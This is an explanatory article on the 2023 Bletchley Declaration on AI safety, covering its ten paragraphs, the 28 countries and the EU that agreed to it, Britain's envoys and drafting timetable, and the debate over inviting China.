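# Negotiating the Bletchley Declaration among 28 countries and the European Union

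## What the declaration says and who agreed to it

The Bletchley Declaration is a political statement on the opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The British government published it on 1 November 2023, the opening day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the house in Buckinghamshire where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, agreed to it, as did the European Union. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the two-day summit, according to the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). While drafting the text, officials called it "the communiqué", the usual diplomatic term for a joint statement from a meeting of governments.

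The declaration has no legal force. The official text, the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), has no clause on ratification, monitoring or enforcement. The governments "affirm", "recognise", "welcome", "note", "encourage" and, at their firmest, "resolve", which is the language of a political statement; a treaty would use "shall". The word "commit" does not occur in the ten paragraphs, although a British minister, Paul Scully, told Parliament a week later that the declaration had "committed countries" to work together on a shared scientific understanding of the risks. His statement, which the government repeated in the House of Lords as UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), fairly describes the intention but is slightly stronger than the wording. A government that ignored the declaration would go back on its public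 word but face no penalty under the text.

The official page carries no signatures. It lists the participants under the words "The countries represented were". The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the page that introduces the text, describes a declaration "agreed by countries attending". Officials and journalists still say that countries signed it. Scully told Parliament that 28 governments had signed, and the Australian Government uses the same verb. The law firm Burness Paull reports that three people took the stage to sign: Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, Wu Zhaohui, China's Vice-Minister of Science and Technology, and Michelle Donelan, Britain's Technology Secretary. The official text neither confirms nor rules out this account. Whether anyone physically signed makes no legal difference for a document of this kind, and in most accounts "signed" means only that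 a government allowed its name to be listed.

### The ten paragraphs

The declaration opens with AI's potential to improve human wellbeing, peace and prosperity. The governments affirm that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. They also welcome earlier international work on growth, sustainable development, innovation and human rights.

The second paragraph lists areas of everyday life where AI systems already operate, including housing, employment, transport, education, health and justice. The governments want the technology to benefit public services, food security, science, clean energy, biodiversity and climate, and to help the world progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, which United Nations members have set for 2030.

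The declaration's third paragraph is about harms from AI already in use. It mostly lists issues: human rights, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, regulation, safety, human oversight, ethics, bias, privacy and data protection. A separate sentence covers AI that manipulates content or generates deceptive content. The governments call all of these issues "critically important" without ranking them.

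The declaration reaches frontier AI, the subject for which Britain had called the summit, only in its fourth paragraph. It defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, and relevant narrow systems, built for a particular purpose, whose capabilities could cause harm. Both kinds must match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models. The definition sets no threshold for computing power or test scores, so the frontier moves whenever the best models improve.

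The same paragraph identifies two sources of danger, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment is the field's word for the match between what a system does and what people want it to do, so the second danger is that a system acts against what people intend. The governments say both dangers arise partly because nobody fully understands these capabilities, which makes them hard to predict. They are particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation, and they accept that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

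The fifth paragraph covers cooperation and is the most heavily qualified of the ten. On AI risks in general, the governments resolve to work through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", a phrase that covers bodies such as the United Nations, the OECD (the organisation of mostly rich market economies), the G7 and the G20 without naming them. They recognise that countries should consider the importance of a pro-innovation and proportionate approach to regulation, which stops short of requiring one. Countries may classify risks according to their national circumstances and their own law. The language is firmer on frontier AI, where the governments resolve to intensify their cooperation, bring in further countries, and "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks.

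The sixth paragraph gives a role to governments, international bodies, companies, civil society and universities. The governments also welcome policies that could help developing countries build their own AI capacity and use AI for sustainable growth. They note the importance of bridging the digital divide, the gap in access to technology between and within countries.

The Bletchley Declaration says that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, which they should meet through safety testing, evaluations and other appropriate measures. The governments also encourage "all relevant actors" to be open, in a "context-appropriate" way, about their plans for measuring, monitoring and reducing dangerous capabilities. The declaration does not name any companies.

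The eighth paragraph sets a two-part agenda for frontier AI. First, the governments will identify the safety risks that concern them all and build a shared scientific understanding of them. Second, each country will build its own "risk-based policies", working with the others as appropriate. This second part includes more transparency from private developers, metrics for evaluating models, tools for testing them, and expertise inside the public sector.

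To carry the agenda forward, the governments offer support in the ninth paragraph for an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety, to complement existing collaborations. In the tenth, they promise a continuing global dialogue and further research, and say they look forward to meeting again in 2024, the only date in the declaration.

### Who is on the list

The list published in November 2023 names 29 participants, which are the European Union and 28 countries, including Britain. IT Professionals NZ's *Responsible AI toolkits launched as nations release the Bletchley Declaration on AI* describes the countries as Britain and 27 other nations. The Reuters report from the day, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023), counts the EU separately from the countries. Other sources count the same list more loosely.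 The UK Government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI*, refers to 28 countries "including the US, EU and China", while the law firm Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* counts 29 governments.

All seven G7 members agreed to the declaration: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain also joined individually, while the other 21 EU member states were represented only through the EU. The other countries were Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine in Europe; Australia, China, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea in Asia and the Pacific; Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda in Africa; and Brazil and Chile in Latin America. Russia is not listed. A body that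 is not a state could join because a note at the foot of the text defines "governments" and "countries" to include international organisations acting within their own legislative or executive powers.

New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit, and the British government added a line to the official page on 13 February 2025. In her release *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, Judith Collins, the New Zealand technology minister, announced that the country was joining "the UK's Bletchley Declaration", which she called an important international agreement. The declaration has no procedure for new countries to join, though its fifth paragraph looks forward to cooperation with further countries. New Zealand accepted the ten paragraphs unchanged.

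No company is on the list, although opposition members of the German parliament, citing press reports, wrote that eight technology companies had signed the declaration. China agreed to the whole declaration, although some accounts say it refused to sign part of it. Both mistakes recur, and both probably come from confusion with a different document from the following day, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), in which ten countries and the European Union, along with ten companies, backed cooperation on testing new models. China is not among the countries named there, but its absence does not by itself show that it refused anything.

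### How a consensus text works

Governments agree on a communiqué by consensus, not by vote. The host sends a draft to the other governments, they reply with objections and proposed wording, and the host revises it until no government objects strongly enough to stay out. Each participant can withhold its name, so every sentence has to be acceptable to all of them. Officials called sherpas negotiate the text on a leader's behalf before the leaders or ministers meet. The Prime Minister's two envoys, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, did this for Britain. Germany named Daniela Brönstrup of its economics ministry as sherpa and Benjamin Brake of its digital ministry as her deputy, the German government told parliament in January 2024 (Bundesregierung, *Internationaler Gipfel und Deklaration zu Künstlicher Intelligenz in Bletchley Park*).

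The closest thing to a public inside account of the negotiations comes from a German parliamentary committee, which questioned ministers and officials two weeks after the summit. Daniela Kluckert, a junior minister in the digital ministry, told the committee that the participating states had been able to agree on the communiqué in advance. According to the minutes, the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), she added that the European Union had collected the European positions and negotiated with the other countries. When a member asked whether anything had stood out in dealings with China, Saudi Arabia or Brazil, Kluckert replied that Germany had not negotiated with them directly. By her account, then, the 28 countries did not all negotiate with one another individually, and at least some European objections went through the EU before reaching Britain or China.

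The right to withhold its name from a declaration gives some governments more bargaining power than others. This is a general point about bargaining that no participant has confirmed for Bletchley, but a host that wanted China and the United States to endorse the same text could far less easily lose either of them than lose a smaller country. The need for wording that everyone can accept also affects what a text says. "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" occurs five times in the declaration, and the formula about national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks occurs twice. Such phrases let a government agree to a sentence without agreeing to change what it does.

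They also let readers interpret the same sentence differently. German opposition members asked whether the wording on national circumstances rejected any common worldwide approach to regulation. The German government said no and pointed to its support for a UN advisory body that was to draw up options for global governance. The wording is compatible with both readings, which may be part of why it stayed in the declaration.

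Maximilian Mordhorst, a member of the Free Democrats, then part of Germany's governing coalition, criticized the outcome, telling the committee that the states had managed only a "Minimalkonsens" (minimal consensus). He was not speaking as a negotiator. The term describes the text's legal weakness better than it describes the fourth paragraph, in which all 28 countries and the EU agreed that catastrophic harm was possible.

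### What the evidence can show

The talks were private, but there are four kinds of evidence about them. The final text is the most reliable. It shows what every participant was willing to accept, but not who asked for a phrase or what others had removed. When a paragraph on development suits developing countries, for example, it is reasonable to infer from their interests that some of them wanted it, but Britain may have written it unasked to win them over.

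Bloomberg quoted parts of a draft dated 16 October 2023. Comparing those passages with the published version shows that some wording changed in the last two weeks. The comparison does not show which governments were behind the changes, or whether sentences Bloomberg did not quote also changed.

Participants' recollections are better evidence of motive, but each person saw only part of the process, and most had an interest in presenting their own side well. Their remarks also need to be read closely. Brake told the Bundestag committee that Germany had worked hard beforehand to give the opportunities of AI a place on the summit's agenda, which resulted in a session on the second day. His colleague Anna Christmann said that Vice-Chancellor Robert Habeck had wanted opportunities mentioned at the very start of a separate leaders' summary. Neither credited Germany with the first paragraph of the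 declaration, although it also begins with opportunities.

A government's official statements are good evidence of what it wanted the public to think it had agreed to. In the chair's summary, which is Britain's alone, the UK Government reports many disagreements without naming who was on either side. It writes that "multiple participants" thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing, and that there was "a debate" about open-source models.

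Freedom-of-information law has so far revealed almost nothing about the negotiations. The Scottish Government's *Correspondence relating to the UK Government's AI safety summit* includes most of its correspondence about the summit, but withholds some material under exemptions for internal drafts, officials' advice and confidential communications. Scotland was in any case not a party to the talks. The British department responsible for the summit answered a request about its cost, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) puts the figure at £27.7 million. No draft of the declaration or written comments from any delegation appear to have been released under freedom-of-information law in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands or New Zealand. If the European Union collected its members' positions as Kluckert described, its institutions probably hold written records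 of them, which would show more about the bargaining than anything now public.

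## Britain's aims, its two envoys and the drafting timetable

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's Prime Minister, traces the summit to a Downing Street meeting with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three leading AI companies. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) dates the meeting to May 2023. Three years later, in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of the podcast Tools and Weapons, Sunak recalled them telling him that their technology was improving faster than they had expected and that political leaders would have to deal with new risks during his time in office. He says he told his staff the next day that world leaders needed a forum dedicated to AI, and that companies would have to attend because private firms were building this technology, whereas governments had built nuclear weapons.

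Rishi Sunak announced the plan for a summit in June and wanted to hold it within six months. In an interview with Brad Smith, who attended the summit for Microsoft, he recalls that some people inside the British government doubted they could manage it. He also wanted Britain to position itself well in AI. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, said in August that the summit would "help cement our position as the home of safe innovation". Sunak now advises both Microsoft and Anthropic, so neither he nor Smith had much reason to dwell on what went badly.

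### The case for a short text, agreed quickly

Clifford gave the fullest version of the British case to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November 2023, a week after the declaration came out (*Oral evidence*, 2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured training cost of about $60 million. Clifford expected OpenAI and others to release models in 2024 that had taken 10 to 100 times that investment. More investment had so far produced more capable models, but neither governments nor developers could predict what a particular model would be able to do. By default, developers would then release it to a very broad range of people, some of them hostile.

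If that forecast was right, governments had about a year to agree on what worried them. Clifford did not think they could leave the matter to the companies. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, which he called responsible, but it had no significant competitor at the time. He expected much stronger commercial pressure to release the next model early. Only national security agencies had the knowledge to test for the worst cyber and biological threats.

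A general text was easier to agree quickly. Clifford told the committee that Britain "obviously had to keep the declaration relatively high-level", and that United Nations processes traditionally take a long time. He said that in the summer he and his colleagues would probably have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda.

The government had a separate argument for confining the summit to frontier AI. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) named two categories of risk for the summit to focus on, misuse and loss of control. It considered misinformation, bias and mass automation "best addressed by the existing international processes", along with each country's own, though it did not dismiss them. The government wanted the summit to complement existing work, including that of the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7, without duplicating it. The narrow scope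 also kept the declaration from reopening arguments about AI that the same countries were already having elsewhere, an advantage the government did not mention.

The case for urgency was vulnerable because it depended on a forecast. Clifford himself told the committee that the risk from the models of the day was relatively low. A defender of the British position can answer that a non-binding statement required very little of governments, so they would lose little if the forecast turned out to be wrong. But a summit directs a great deal of limited attention, which a wrong forecast could draw away from other problems. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, gives an earlier example in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He recalls that governments once warned in good faith of a "Cyber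 9/11" that never came, and meanwhile gave too little attention to the ordinary software flaws behind daily theft and disruption. Martin nevertheless thought the summit was a very good idea.

### A thin layer and a thick one

After leaving government, Clifford spoke to Jordan Schneider, the host of a podcast on China and technology, in ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*. He described Bletchley as an attempt to build two layers of agreement. One was meant to be truly global, and Britain expected it to be "thin". The other, among Western countries, was already "quite thick and getting thicker".

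The declaration belongs to the thin layer, as does the plan for a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, which ministers from all 28 countries backed on the second day. The thick layer was the testing agreement of 2 November, under which developers would work with governments, including their national security bodies, to test the next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. Britain called the countries in this layer "like-minded". "Western" describes them only loosely, because Clifford listed them as the G7 plus Singapore, South Korea and Australia.

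On the second day, Sunak chaired a session for like-minded countries and companies while Donelan, in a separate room, chaired one for ministers from all the countries, including China. Britain invited seven companies that had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. It also invited Mistral, a young French company that published its models openly, and Elon Musk's AI company.

The thick agreement was no more binding than the thin one. Clifford told the committee that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The thick agreement was thicker because it specified which companies would give which governments access to their models, and at what stage. The declaration's request to developers for safety testing is general and does not specify who does the testing, when, or with what access.

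Splitting the work this way probably made the declaration easier to negotiate, although neither envoy has said this was the purpose. Britain did not have to write intrusive testing into a text that needed China's consent, and allies who wanted something more concrete could get it in the smaller group. The disadvantage was that countries outside that group, such as Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria, agreed to the declaration but were not parties to the arrangement with the most practical content.

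Clifford says Britain always intended to hold a session for like-minded countries only, and had said publicly "from day one" that the global layer would be thin. The official documents from September offer little support for the second claim. The UK government's announcement of 4 September promised "practical next steps" on frontier AI and "a roadmap for longer-term action", and the introduction to the summit does not mention a separate session. By late October, outside observers expected less. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), published on 26 October, predicts that the summit will not produce a new international regulatory framework but could be an important first step.

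### Clifford and Black

The UK government named its two envoys on 10 August 2023 in *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced*. Their job was to rally leading AI nations, companies and experts behind a shared approach to reducing the risks of AI.

Matt Clifford came from technology investment. In 2011 he co-founded Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies and raised £130 million in 2022, according to Edgar's *UK Government Adds Industry Leaders for Inaugural AI Safety Summit*. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds ambitious research. The government called him one of the only people from the private sector to take on this kind of diplomatic role. In September he became vice-chair of the advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team that studied the risks of advanced models.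 He was appointed to unite the taskforce's work with the summit preparations, according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement.

Jonathan Black was a career official who had negotiated for Britain before. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, where he held a fellowship while on leave from the civil service, he worked at the Treasury under both Labour and Conservative chancellors and was one of Britain's principal Brexit negotiators from 2017 to 2019. From 2019 to 2022 he was a deputy national security adviser and the Prime Minister's G7 and G20 sherpa, including during Britain's G7 presidency in 2021.

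No public source describes how Clifford and Black divided their work, but Clifford's account does not fit a simple split in which he handled the companies and Black the countries. Clifford went to Beijing with other members of the summit team, spent a lot of time with the European Commission, and described being in contact with the White House and the US Department of Commerce weekly at first and daily by the end.

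A larger team supported them. Emran Mian, a senior official in Donelan's department, told the committee that the civil servants who had been contributing to the G7's work on AI also set up the summit. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, led the government's approach to the subject, including the summit, according to his Oxford Martin School profile, *Henry de Zoete*. He became one of Britain's two lead negotiators for the next summit, in Seoul.

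Clifford told ChinaTalk that he worked on the summit for only ten weeks, followed by a two-week handover. On 8 November he told the parliamentary committee that he had arrived in the department ten weeks earlier. Both accounts place his start in the second half of August, about two or three weeks after his appointment was announced.

When Schneider asked what training he would have wanted, Clifford said he had to learn "different modes of influence". In a start-up, people who own shares have a common reason to make the company succeed. Governments have no equivalent, so he had to work out what motivated officials in Britain and especially abroad. His knowledge of AI helped with only part of this. He had arrived with a fairly narrow idea of what Britain wanted on AI and what it could offer in return, but found that AI was one item among many in Britain's relationship with each country.

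He gave the example of technology companies. While he was asking them to cooperate on safety, Parliament was completing the Online Safety Act, a law on internet content that some of them disliked, and he could not discuss AI with them as if the law did not exist. He said the same was true of countries, but did not name one. His remark makes the final wording harder to interpret, because the text would read the same whether a government agreed with a phrase or accepted it to protect its trade or security relationship with Britain. The remark does not show that any government accepted a phrase for that reason.

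Public knowledge of the British side comes mainly from Clifford and Sunak. Black discussed the summit afterwards on a podcast of the ANU National Security College in Australia. His later biography, the Ditchley Foundation's *Jonathan Black*, lists his role without describing the talks, as does de Zoete's profile. Donelan does not appear to have given a public account of the negotiations since. In a speech at the Delhi summit in February 2026, Sunak said that the first summit began with safety because there were new risks that governments had to avoid, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Rishi Sunak* (2026). He did not discuss how the governments agreed on the text.

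### From the envoys' appointment to publication

On 10 August the summit had envoys but no confirmed date. *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), a note from the same day by the law firm Akin Gump, lists other open questions: whom Britain would invite, what the summit would produce, who in the government was in charge, and whether China could take part. The firm wrote that many people worried the summit would not happen on schedule.

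By 4 September the government had settled on 1 and 2 November. That day it published five objectives and announced that Clifford and Black were beginning formal discussions with countries and companies. The objectives were

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action;
- a process for international cooperation;
- safety measures for individual organisations to take;
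- joint research, including on the evaluation of models and on standards;
- a demonstration of how safe AI could do good around the world.

All five have a counterpart among the declaration's ten paragraphs.

The UK government published its introduction to the summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), on 25 September. It contains, in almost the same words, the declaration's definition of frontier AI, its two categories of risk and the idea that some narrow systems may be dangerous enough to include. Clifford told the committee that the meaning of frontier AI had been contentious before the process started. If so, Britain largely won that argument, using language it had published more than a month before the summit. The government said it had consulted people outside government when it set the objectives, so some of the language may have come from others.

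Sunak says his team went on a global tour, "visiting every single capital, every single company", which is almost certainly an exaggeration. Smith remembers meeting the envoys at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond. There is no public itinerary, and neither Clifford nor Sunak has given dates for the visits.

The only publicly known draft is dated 16 October, six weeks after formal talks began. The government released the summit programme the same day, according to a chronology in notes by the law firm White & Case. Bloomberg's report on the draft, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of catastrophic harm* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023), appeared on 19 October and cited a separate document in which officials set 25 October as the target for final wording. This left delegations nine days to comment on the draft, and Britain another week before the summit opened.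 The reporters also described British proposals for a science report and for follow-up meetings every six months. They expected attendees from 28 countries, the same number that eventually agreed to the declaration.

One of their sources said that the British government was close to a final version. Delegations may therefore have seen earlier drafts, or they may have accepted most of the 16 October draft at first reading. That draft may have been the first full text that some governments received. The number of drafting rounds and the delegations' comments are not public.

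Whether officials met the 25 October target is also unknown. Kluckert, the German junior minister, told the Bundestag committee that the states had agreed the communiqué in advance. Sunak recalled less certainty, saying of the summit's agreements in the Tools and Weapons interview that "you never know until you get there", and calling such meetings a little last-minute. The two accounts could both be accurate, because Sunak was speaking of all the summit's agreements, including the testing arrangement announced on the second day, while the declaration had to be ready for the first day.

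The timetable gave the public little opportunity to influence the text. Clifford answered questions on the social network X on 2 October, and the government arranged four partner events to inform its planning for the summit. The Alan Turing Institute and the British Academy held theirs on 11 and 12 October, just before the date of the draft, and the technology trade body techUK held its event the day after the draft date. The Royal Society held its event on 25 October, the day officials hoped to finish the wording. All these discussions could still inform the summit, but the last two came very late for anyone who wanted to change the declaration.

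On 25 October, a week before the declaration, the government published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Sunak announced a British AI Safety Institute the next day, and the government added a list of confirmed attendees to its website on 31 October. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, writes in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that Britain did not have confirmation from key delegates until very late. The declaration came out on 1 November, just under twelve weeks after the envoys were appointed.

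### Was it an easy case?

Schneider put the main criticism to Clifford directly, saying that Bletchley felt to him like "an easy case" because governments can readily agree that a new technology is important. The hard part would come when they tried to set limits. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is blunter and dismisses the result as a jumble of "commonplace platitudes". *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it’s a solid start* (Meyer, 2023), which appeared on the day the declaration was published, is milder.

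"I think that's fair," Clifford told Schneider, but he argued that a thin text was still worth having. He said that in late 2023 China felt well behind in AI and was willing to talk. A few months later its companies had recovered some confidence, and he was not sure Britain could have obtained even this much if the summit had been held the following May. The declaration recorded what countries could agree on at the time, and he hoped it would carry that agreement into less favourable times. He said it had also encouraged contact among academics and companies, including from China, and called the achievement small but important.

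Good evidence suggests that arranging the summit was difficult. In August Britain could not say when it would take place or whether China would come, and Sunak needed American support for inviting China. Gill judged that, two weeks before the summit, the full set of results, including the testing agreement and the future summits, would have seemed at the upper end of what was plausible.

The text itself seems to have caused less trouble. Sunak remembers no major resistance abroad to the idea of a summit, and Clifford found the Chinese more willing to talk than he had expected. Britain was reportedly close to a final version two weeks before the opening. Clifford told the parliamentary committee that open-source models, the breadth of the term "safety" and the place of poorer countries had raised difficult questions, but he had been asked about both the communiqué and the roundtable discussions,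 and he said the questions remained unanswered. The negotiators could leave them unanswered because the text was so general, which supports Schneider's criticism.

The claim that the declaration gave countries a shared language is only partly convincing. It gave 28 governments a definition of frontier AI that they had not previously endorsed together and that officials could later quote to one another. But Clifford was struck in Beijing by how closely Chinese researchers' categories of risk resembled Western ones, so to that extent the governments recorded a vocabulary that specialists already shared. Having both China and the United States endorse it was new, and Sunak is right that neither could be counted on to accept a text that suited the other.

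Martin wrote that people at Bletchley disagreed politely but fundamentally about the main danger, with some fearing extinction and others seeing mostly benefits. He still thought the summit worthwhile because he believed the alternative was no discussion at all. That belief is hard to test. Other bodies were already discussing AI in general, but none had brought governments and companies together on frontier safety.

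Efforts to build the bridge Clifford hoped for have had mixed results. The summits continued in South Korea, France and India. In 2026 Sunak welcomed reports that the American and Chinese presidents might discuss AI, though he did not claim Bletchley had caused this. But neither the United States nor Britain signed the declaration at the 2025 Paris summit.

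## China's invitation and the terms on which it agreed

Britain confirmed on 19 September 2023, six weeks before the summit, that it had invited China. James Cleverly, the Foreign Secretary, argued that the government could not keep the public safe from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading countries in the field. By then, several disputes over security had strained relations with Beijing, among them one about a researcher in Parliament whom police had arrested under the Official Secrets Act, according to LBC's *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023). The researcher denied the allegations, HuffPost UK noted.

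### The dispute in Britain

Clifford told ChinaTalk that the government decided early on that an international conversation about governing AI would not be credible unless Britain included China or at least invited it. Sunak hedged in the same way in a speech on 26 October, when he argued that a serious AI strategy meant "at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. He conceded that he could not be completely certain the Chinese would come (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*).

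Ministers also presented the invitation as ordinary China policy. When an MP asked what it meant for national security, Scully replied on 17 October that Britain protected its institutions and infrastructure, aligned with partners, and engaged with China where that served the national interest. He added that the summit would deal with misuse of AI for biological and cyber attacks. Parallel Parliament's *China* (2023) reproduces his answer.

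The loudest objections came from Sunak's own party. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said in September that Britain should leave China out because it was not part of the "free world". In October he called the invitation "astonishing" and said that engagement only made Britain look weak and that the government's stance smelled of appeasement.

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as Prime Minister, wrote to him asking him to reconsider the invitation. Her letter appeared on X less than a week before the summit, according to City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*. She accused the Chinese state of using technology to oppress millions of people and to attack freedom and democracy. HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* quotes the letter at greater length, including her claim that Beijing sees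 AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She added that no reasonable person would expect China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit, given its attitude to international law.

Truss also cited Britain's 2020 decision to remove all equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* quotes her as writing that the concerns behind that decision should also have informed the guest list. Oliver Dowden had made the decision as digital secretary. By October 2023 he was Deputy Prime Minister and was defending the invitation on Sunak's behalf.

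The comparison with Huawei is a loose one. Removing Huawei's equipment ended Britain's dependence on a supplier inside its own network, whereas a seat at a conference gave China no access to British systems. The comparison fits the testing of unreleased AI models much better, and Britain kept China out of that part of the summit. Her doubt about China's word also matters less for a declaration that imposed no obligations, although it is a good reason not to treat China's agreement as a guarantee.

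Her complaint about surveillance is harder to answer. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports a milder version of it from Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher. Huang said China did advanced research on computer vision and used it for surveillance at home, perhaps contrary to the values it had endorsed in many international agreements. The declaration lists human rights and privacy among its critically important issues. By agreeing to that list, China got some credit for principles that its critics say it ignores, and Britain had no way to make China follow them.

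Conservatives who wanted a tougher line on Beijing were divided over the invitation. Bob Seely, a member of the Foreign Affairs Committee, told Forrest and Devlin that it was "broadly good news". He thought China might find out what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but he did not want to exclude it before talks had started. He expected open and closed societies to compete for the countries in between, including India and those in the Middle East and South America. Several of those countries were also at Bletchley and would have noticed if China, one of the two leading AI powers, had been missing.

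Two days before the summit opened, Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) argued that the summit could help Britain assert itself in AI governance, provided Britain took a delicate approach to China.

### How allies reacted

The clearest report of allied unease concerns Japan, which held the G7 presidency in 2023. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei, citing British and Japanese government sources, reported that Britain was keen to invite China but Japan thought it too early because the G7 had not yet reached its own consensus. Nikkei's report is cited here from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in a quarrel between two G7 members. The G7 announced a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October, two days before the summit opened. This may have eased Japan's concern about the timing, though no Japanese official is known to have said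 so.

The United States is not known to have objected publicly to the invitation. The White House announced that Vice-President Kamala Harris would attend, and Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, shared a stage with Wu Zhaohui at the opening session. But Raimondo's department had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China on 17 October, one day after the date on the draft communiqué. According to Henshall, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of violating the principles of competition and a market economy. China still accepted the invitation. LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023) reports that Dowden confirmed this on 26 October.

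Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Henshall that American diplomats often try to keep shared concerns such as climate, space debris and biological risk separate from the rivalry with China. In their view, he said, China keeps subordinating those issues to the rivalry. If officials in Washington thought the same about AI, they had reason to expect little from China's presence, though not necessarily to block it.

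### The talks in Beijing

Clifford told ChinaTalk that the talks in Beijing were "much more pushing on an open door" than the summit team had probably expected, given how badly Britain and China were getting on over technology. Both companies and officials wanted to talk. The Chinese government was also very keen for its academics and some of its companies to attend, which the British had not taken for granted.

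At the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, the team attended a presentation on risk and safety. Clifford remembers hearing about autonomous replication and augmentation, meaning AI systems that copy and improve themselves without human help. The researchers also discussed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. He said the list could have come from a post on a Western online forum for effective altruism, a movement whose members helped make extreme AI risk a subject of debate.

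Schneider was not surprised, because he thought the Chinese discussion came from the Western one. Clifford had said he did not know how much of the similarity had a common cause. If Schneider is right, researchers in both countries shared a vocabulary because they read the same work, which is not evidence that the two governments reached the same conclusion separately. A research institute does not speak for the Chinese state in any case. The shared vocabulary probably made the declaration easier to draft, since Chinese officials could ask their own experts what "issues of control" meant.

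The Guardian reported that Britain spent weeks persuading China to come, partly by offering it access to both days of the summit. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that China agreed readily, and it fits better with what British ministers were saying at the time. As late as 26 October, Dowden said that he expected the Chinese to attend but that "you wait and see who actually turns up".

Chinese state media had meanwhile complained about the terms. On 18 September, China Daily objected to partial access in *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023). Global Times later cited a September Guardian report that Sunak was considering excluding Chinese officials from half the summit, and quoted Qin An of the China Society of Police Law, who accused "like-minded" countries of following the United States in forming a "small circle" that excluded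 China. Anyone in London who read these articles would have known that a one-day invitation would annoy Beijing, although neither article was a negotiating position.

The two accounts may describe different parts of the talks. Officials in Beijing could have been eager to discuss AI risk, as Clifford found, and still have bargained over which rooms their minister could enter. Clifford also had reason to remember the substance, because that was his part of the job. He was describing talks he had taken part in, and his decision to go to Beijing had turned out well.

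It is unclear when China gained its place on the second day. Forrest and Devlin reported on 26 October that Britain would not invite Chinese officials to day two. Two weeks later, Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Britain had invited ministers from all 28 countries to a session on day two, and that this "was not a change of plan". But he also said that the organisers first planned a broad and inclusive day one, and "then realised" they had enough material to continue with ministers on day two. If the ministerial session was a later addition, it could have been the concession that the Guardian described, or simply a practical response to a crowded agenda. The newspaper may also have confused the whole day with Sunak's restricted session.

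### What China said it wanted

Wu Zhaohui spoke at the opening session on 1 November. In the official translation carried by Reuters, he endorsed "mutual respect, equality and mutual benefits" and said that countries of any size have equal rights to develop and use AI. He offered more dialogue on AI safety with all sides and supported an international governance framework with global participation. According to the South China Morning Post, he also called for countries to share knowledge about AI and make the technology available to the public on open-source terms. He insisted on human control of AI as well, as indicated by the headline of RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023).

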